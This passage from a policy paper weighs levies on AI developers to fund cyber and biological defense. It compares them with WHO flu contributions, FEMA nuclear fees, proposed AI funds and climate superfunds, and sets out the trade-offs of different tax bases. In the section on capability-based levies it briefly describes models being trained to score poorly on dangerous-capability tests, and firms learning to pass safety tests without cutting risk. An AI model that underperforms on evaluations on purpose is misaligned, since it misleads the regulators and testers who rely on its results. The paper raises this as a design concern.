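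The $28 million has also fallen behind the network's running costs, which it was meant to track and which a 2016 survey put at about $122 million. On that figure, companies would owe $61 million, and their payment covers only 23%. The survey was rough, since only 19 laboratories gave complete answers, but the reviewers thought it very likely that costs had risen. WHO's plan for 2024 to 2030, also titled *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework*, still uses the 2010 figure. The agreement allowed the contribution to change with the cost but didn't make the change automatic.

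### What nuclear plants pay for emergency planning

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) helps states and counties prepare for accidents at nuclear power plants. It reviews their plans for warning and evacuating people near each plant, and it evaluates a large exercise there every two years. Congress decided in 1998 that FEMA should recover the full cost of this program from the plants' operators. The money goes into a dedicated fund and stays available until FEMA spends it.

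Each plant site's yearly fee has two parts:

Fee = cost of FEMA's exercise work at that site + (remaining program cost ÷ number of sites)

The program has recently cost about $35 million a year, or a little over $600,000 for each of about 55 sites. If exercise work accounted for $10 million of that, each site would owe an equal share of the other $25 million, about $455,000, plus the cost of its own exercise work. A site that needed $200,000 of exercise work would owe $655,000, less than half of the $1.5 million that a site pays on average for liability insurance. The fee covers planning, while insurance under the Price-Anderson Act covers much of the cost of an actual response.

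The two levies have different justifications. Flu companies don't cause pandemics, but they pay because they use the network's viruses to make their products. Nuclear operators pay because their plants create the danger. Without the plants, nobody would need an evacuation plan for a nuclear accident, so it is fair for operators to pay the whole cost.

AI developers benefit from public defenses that make it safer to release a model, though they don't need those defenses to build it. They also add to the dangers these defenses address, but health agencies and cyber-response teams would exist without AI developers. The case for charging them the full cost is therefore weaker than it is for nuclear operators, but the case for charging them part of it is stronger than it is for flu companies.

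Under the flu agreement, WHO can, as a last resort, cut off a manufacturer's access to the viruses if it won't sign an agreement to provide products. That would be hard to copy for AI, because developers don't depend on a disease laboratory or a volunteer maintainer in the same way, so an AI levy would probably need the force of law.

### Proposed AI funds and where their money would go

Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, has proposed an AI Horizon Fund, which large AI companies would pay into. *AI for America*, a roadmap from his office, describes a federal trust fund whose spending would not depend on Congress's yearly budget decisions. The roadmap doesn't set a rate, but it suggests basing payments on a company's use of power, water and land, on profits from advertising tools that use AI, or on windfall revenue.

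The fund's money would go to training workers and to energy and water infrastructure. Its stated purposes don't include cyber or biological defense. Kelly wants programs that teach the cybersecurity skills needed to protect the power grid, so some trainees might work in cyber defense.

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, AI data centers, the chips and equipment they use, or advanced robotics. Each would have to issue enough new stock to give the Treasury half of the company, so a company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million. This main tax would apply once, but whenever a company issued more stock later, it would have to give the government a matching amount.

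Congress could spend 5% of the fund's value each year, less the cost of running it. For every $1 trillion of company value, the fund would hold $500 billion and could pay out up to $25 billion a year. The bill reserves this money for direct payments to Americans and for living standards, including health care, education and housing. It doesn't mention defenses against cyberattacks or biological weapons. Congress could perhaps fund some disease surveillance as health care, but the bill wouldn't require it.

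The bill might also affect safety through company boards. A seven-member commission, with public safety among its goals, would vote the government's shares and place its representatives on the boards. A board that was half public might buy a safeguard that private owners had declined. But the tax alone wouldn't lead private owners to buy it. In the worked example, the $40 million safeguard saves the developer $20 million a year. If the government owned half the company, private owners would pay $20 million of the cost and get $10 million of the saving.

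The legal scholar Kevin Frazier has proposed an AI superfund modeled on Vermont's 2024 climate law. "Superfund" is the nickname of the 1980 toxic waste law. Vermont's law applies to companies whose fossil fuels caused more than a billion metric tons of greenhouse gas emissions from 1995 to 2024. The state estimates what those emissions have cost it, charges each company for its share, and spends the money on adapting to climate change, for example by improving drains and roads.

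An AI fund that copied Vermont's law would pay for adaptation, including the measures Bernardi and colleagues recommended for victims of AI misuse. It could fund cyber and biological defense more naturally than Kelly's or Sanders's fund, if the legislature listed those defenses among its purposes. But Vermont's formula works because a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. AI has no equivalent unit, since two models trained with the same computing power may give attackers very different amounts of help.

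The US Chamber of Commerce and the American Petroleum Institute challenged Vermont's law in federal court in December 2024, and the federal government sued in May 2025. They argued that federal law governs emissions that cross state borders and that one state can't charge companies for worldwide activity. The federal government also sued New York over a similar 2024 law, which aims to collect $75 billion over 25 years. A state AI superfund would face a similar objection because most models that affect a state's residents come from elsewhere, but a federal levy would avoid that objection.

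Both climate laws also charge companies for past actions. The charges can pay for drains, but they can't change decisions companies have already made. A superfund for past AI models would have the same limit, although developers might be more careful if they expected another one.

### An illustrative levy

If Congress wanted $500 million a year for cyber and biological defense, and frontier developers together earned $100 billion a year from AI, a levy of 0.5% of that revenue would raise the money. That is about 9% of the $5.6 billion that three of the main American defense agencies received for 2024. By Pigou's reasoning about alcohol and the police, the levy would be about the right size if AI had added 9% to the cost of the agencies' work.

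If Congress copied the way WHO divides its flu money, $50 million a year would go to administration, $135 million to a reserve and $315 million to preparedness. The preparedness money could cover repairs to every flaw Anthropic had reported by November ($14.2 million by the earlier upper estimate) and the $5 million the House approved for DNA screening standards. That would leave almost $296 million for surveillance, stockpiles and response teams. After five years, the reserve would hold $675 million.

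The levy could also work alongside liability. After an oil spill, the federal government can start the cleanup with money from a trust fund, which Congress has financed mainly with a small tax on each barrel of oil. The government then seeks repayment from the company responsible. An AI levy could pay a response team straight after an attack, and the government could try to recover the money if investigators traced the attack to a careless developer.

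Faivre and Cen stress that the tax base, meaning what a government taxes, determines who pays and how companies react. The table compares three bases for raising $500 million from three invented companies. Company A has $60 billion in AI revenue and uses 30% of the group's computing power. Company B has $35 billion and uses 45%. Company C, a young company that spends heavily on research, has $5 billion and uses 25%. Only A and B have models that score above a set level on tests of dangerous abilities, so they split the capability levy equally.

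| Base | Company A | Company B | Company C | Who pays little or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $300 million | $175 million | $25 million | Developers that give models away, and companies that record AI income as something else |
| Computing power | $150 million | $225 million | $125 million | Developers that train abroad or find ways to use less computing |
| Measured capability | $250 million | $250 million | Nothing | Developers whose models do badly on the tests, whether or not the result is accurate |

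Revenue is the simplest base for a levy because companies already report it for tax purposes. A levy on revenue also spares companies that have yet to earn much. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, since a company can earn billions from harmless products. AI revenue can also be hard to separate from other income. If a search engine uses AI to answer questions and earns money from advertisements, someone has to decide how much of that money comes from AI. Faivre and Cen suggest counting any product that a company markets as AI. That would be easy to check, though some companies would respond by dropping the label.

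Computing power is closer to what makes a model capable, and cloud companies already measure it to bill their customers. A levy on it would be hard on Company C, which would owe 2.5% of its revenue, while Company A would owe 0.25%. Faivre and Cen point out that large companies could avoid a tax on purchased computing by building their own data centers, so the levy would have to cover internal use as well. Taxing only customers' use of finished models would miss the computing used to train them. A company could also move its training to another country. And as training methods improve, developers can build equally dangerous models with less computing. Sanders's bill tries to deal with this by having the Treasury adjust its computing threshold every year.

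Measured capability is the closest of the three to the actual risk. CAISI or another testing body could check how much a model helps someone trying to break into a network or make a pathogen. But a high score would cost the developer money, which would give it a reason to submit a weaker version for testing or to train the model to do badly on the tests. Faivre and Cen raise a related concern about tax reductions for companies whose models do well on safety tests, since a company may learn to pass the tests without reducing the underlying risk. Such a levy could also deter developers from building models that help defenders, because finding flaws to repair takes much the same skill as finding flaws to attack.

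A developer abroad that gives its model away largely escapes all three levies. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.2, earns nothing when an American downloads the model. It needn't train in the United States, and while CAISI could test the model, collecting a payment would be harder. Congress could charge American cloud companies that sell access to the model, which would cover many legitimate users but not a criminal who runs it on a private machine. American developers would therefore pay for defenses against some attacks that they did nothing to enable. This is a serious objection to calling the levy a charge for harm, but it matters less if the levy simply funds a defense by charging an industry that benefits from it, as the flu contribution does.

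Companies that owe the levy might also move. Faivre and Cen consider taxes on a specific location, such as a data center, the easiest to escape, and taxes on consumption harder because customers are less mobile. A levy on AI sales to American customers would apply to foreign companies that sell subscriptions in the United States, so a developer couldn't avoid it by moving its headquarters. Sanders's bill taxes the company rather than its sales, so it needs several pages of rules for companies that move abroad. It would generally still treat a company as American if its former shareholders owned more than half of the new foreign parent.

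Few customers would notice a 0.5% levy. If a developer passed on all of it, a $20 monthly subscription would cost 10 cents more, and a hospital that spent $1 million a year on AI would pay another $5,000. If competition kept prices down, the developer's investors would bear the cost instead. Faivre and Cen warn that large companies may shift a tax onto smaller businesses that build products on their models. Some customers would be the defenders the levy is meant to help, so Congress might exempt sales to public agencies and hospitals.

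Congress would also need to avoid a sharp threshold. If the levy applied only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue, a company that grew from $499 million to $501 million would owe $2.5 million after earning only $2 million more. Faivre and Cen note that companies often restructure to stay below such cutoffs. Charging only the revenue above $500 million would solve this problem. With three companies, the rate would have to rise only slightly, to about 0.51%.

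### Raising money and changing conduct

This levy, like the flat fee in the worked example, would raise money without making developers more careful. A developer with $20 billion in AI revenue would owe $100 million whether or not it bought the $40 million safeguard. The central charge that Farquhar and colleagues proposed for laboratories would encourage care, because a safer experiment would cost the laboratory less.

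A levy can be worse for safety than billing a single developer. In the earlier example, a developer that would have to pay for the whole $80 million defense bought the safeguard instead. If four developers split the $80 million equally through a levy, that developer saves $40 million by declining the safeguard and pays only $20 million more in levy, so it declines. Its three competitors pay the other $60 million.

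Congress could combine the two purposes by giving developers a discount on the levy, say 25%, if an independent auditor confirmed that they had a particular safeguard. The developer with $20 billion in revenue would then buy the $40 million safeguard, because it would save $25 million on the levy and $20 million in liability. Officials would need to know that the safeguard was worth having, but not the exact odds of an attack. If every company earned the discount, the levy would raise only $375 million, and the rate would have to rise to about 0.67% to bring in $500 million again.

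The discount would not work for a smaller developer with equally dangerous models. A company with $2 billion in revenue would owe $10 million and save only $2.5 million. Congress could offer every company a $25 million credit instead, but that would exceed the smaller company's whole levy, so the government would have to pay it the difference. A revenue levy is good at collecting money from companies that can afford it, but a separate charge based on risk, or a requirement to have the safeguard, would probably work better for changing conduct.

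Faivre and Cen likewise think taxes on profit or revenue work better for redistribution or paying for public oversight than for changing behavior. As a precedent for funding oversight, they cite the fees that tobacco companies pay for the government to regulate them. For the risks of large models, they suggest taxes on unusually high profits, which would collect money from the companies that gain most but wouldn't discourage any particular harmful act.

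### Budget cuts, influence and permission

If Congress raised $500 million from developers and then cut the same amount from the agencies' regular budgets, the country would have no more defense than before. Congress could make this harder by releasing the levy money only if regular funding stayed above a set level. A later Congress could repeal that rule, though it would have to do so openly. Kelly's plan to keep his fund out of the yearly budget process would protect the fund but not the agencies' regular funding.

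A levy that replaces tax money can still succeed if it is meant to change who pays. To relieve taxpayers, Congress made nuclear operators pay for all of FEMA's planning around their plants, and the fee did that. An AI levy that replaced some of the agencies' funding would likewise move part of the cost from taxpayers to developers. It would fail only if its purpose was to buy more defense. Buying more defense seems more useful now, given the 2025 cuts at the national cyber agency, so the law should state that purpose.

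Companies that pay for a defense may also expect a say in it. In the flu program, companies helped design the payment formula, and WHO consulted them on the rules for spending the reserve. But governments decide how to divide the money, through WHO's executive board, and eight outside experts review the spending plans. The larger risk is that a company can delay its payment, and an AI levy would be more exposed to that than the flu program because Company A provides 60% of the money in the example. If the tax authorities collected the levy and paid it into a fund, as they do with other taxes, Company A couldn't pressure a response team by threatening to pay late.

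Developers could have more influence while Congress was writing the law. Faivre and Cen expect AI companies to lobby for narrow definitions and exemptions, and cite evidence that companies that lobby tend to pay lower tax rates. The people who would benefit from better defenses are too scattered to lobby in the same way. One likely result is a levy that falls on small companies and spares large ones. A simple base with few exemptions would leave less to bargain over, which is another advantage of basing the levy on revenue.

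A levy based on revenue would also give the agencies a financial stake in the industry's sales. If AI sales fell by half after a disaster, the levy would raise only $250 million, just when the agencies needed more. Agencies might therefore hesitate to issue warnings that could hurt sales. The reserve would help cover the shortfall, and a fixed yearly budget, with the fund absorbing changes in levy revenue, would help keep agencies from withholding warnings.

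Finally, Faivre and Cen worry that companies may treat a tax as permission to do harm. A developer that had paid $100 million toward public defense might argue that it had done its part and could weaken its own safeguards. The argument would be partly right, since a safeguard is worth less where a defense works, but paying for a defense doesn't guarantee that it works. A regulator should therefore base any relaxation of safeguard requirements on tests of the defense, and the law could specify that paying the levy is not evidence of due care.

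Nuclear operators' experience suggests that a fee and strict rules can coexist. Operators pay FEMA, but they can't run a plant unless the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is also satisfied that people nearby can be protected in an emergency. In 1983, Suffolk County, New York, concluded that it couldn't safely evacuate residents after an accident at the new Shoreham plant on Long Island, and it refused to take part in the planning. After a long dispute, the owner agreed in 1989 to close the plant, which had cost billions of dollars and never entered commercial operation.
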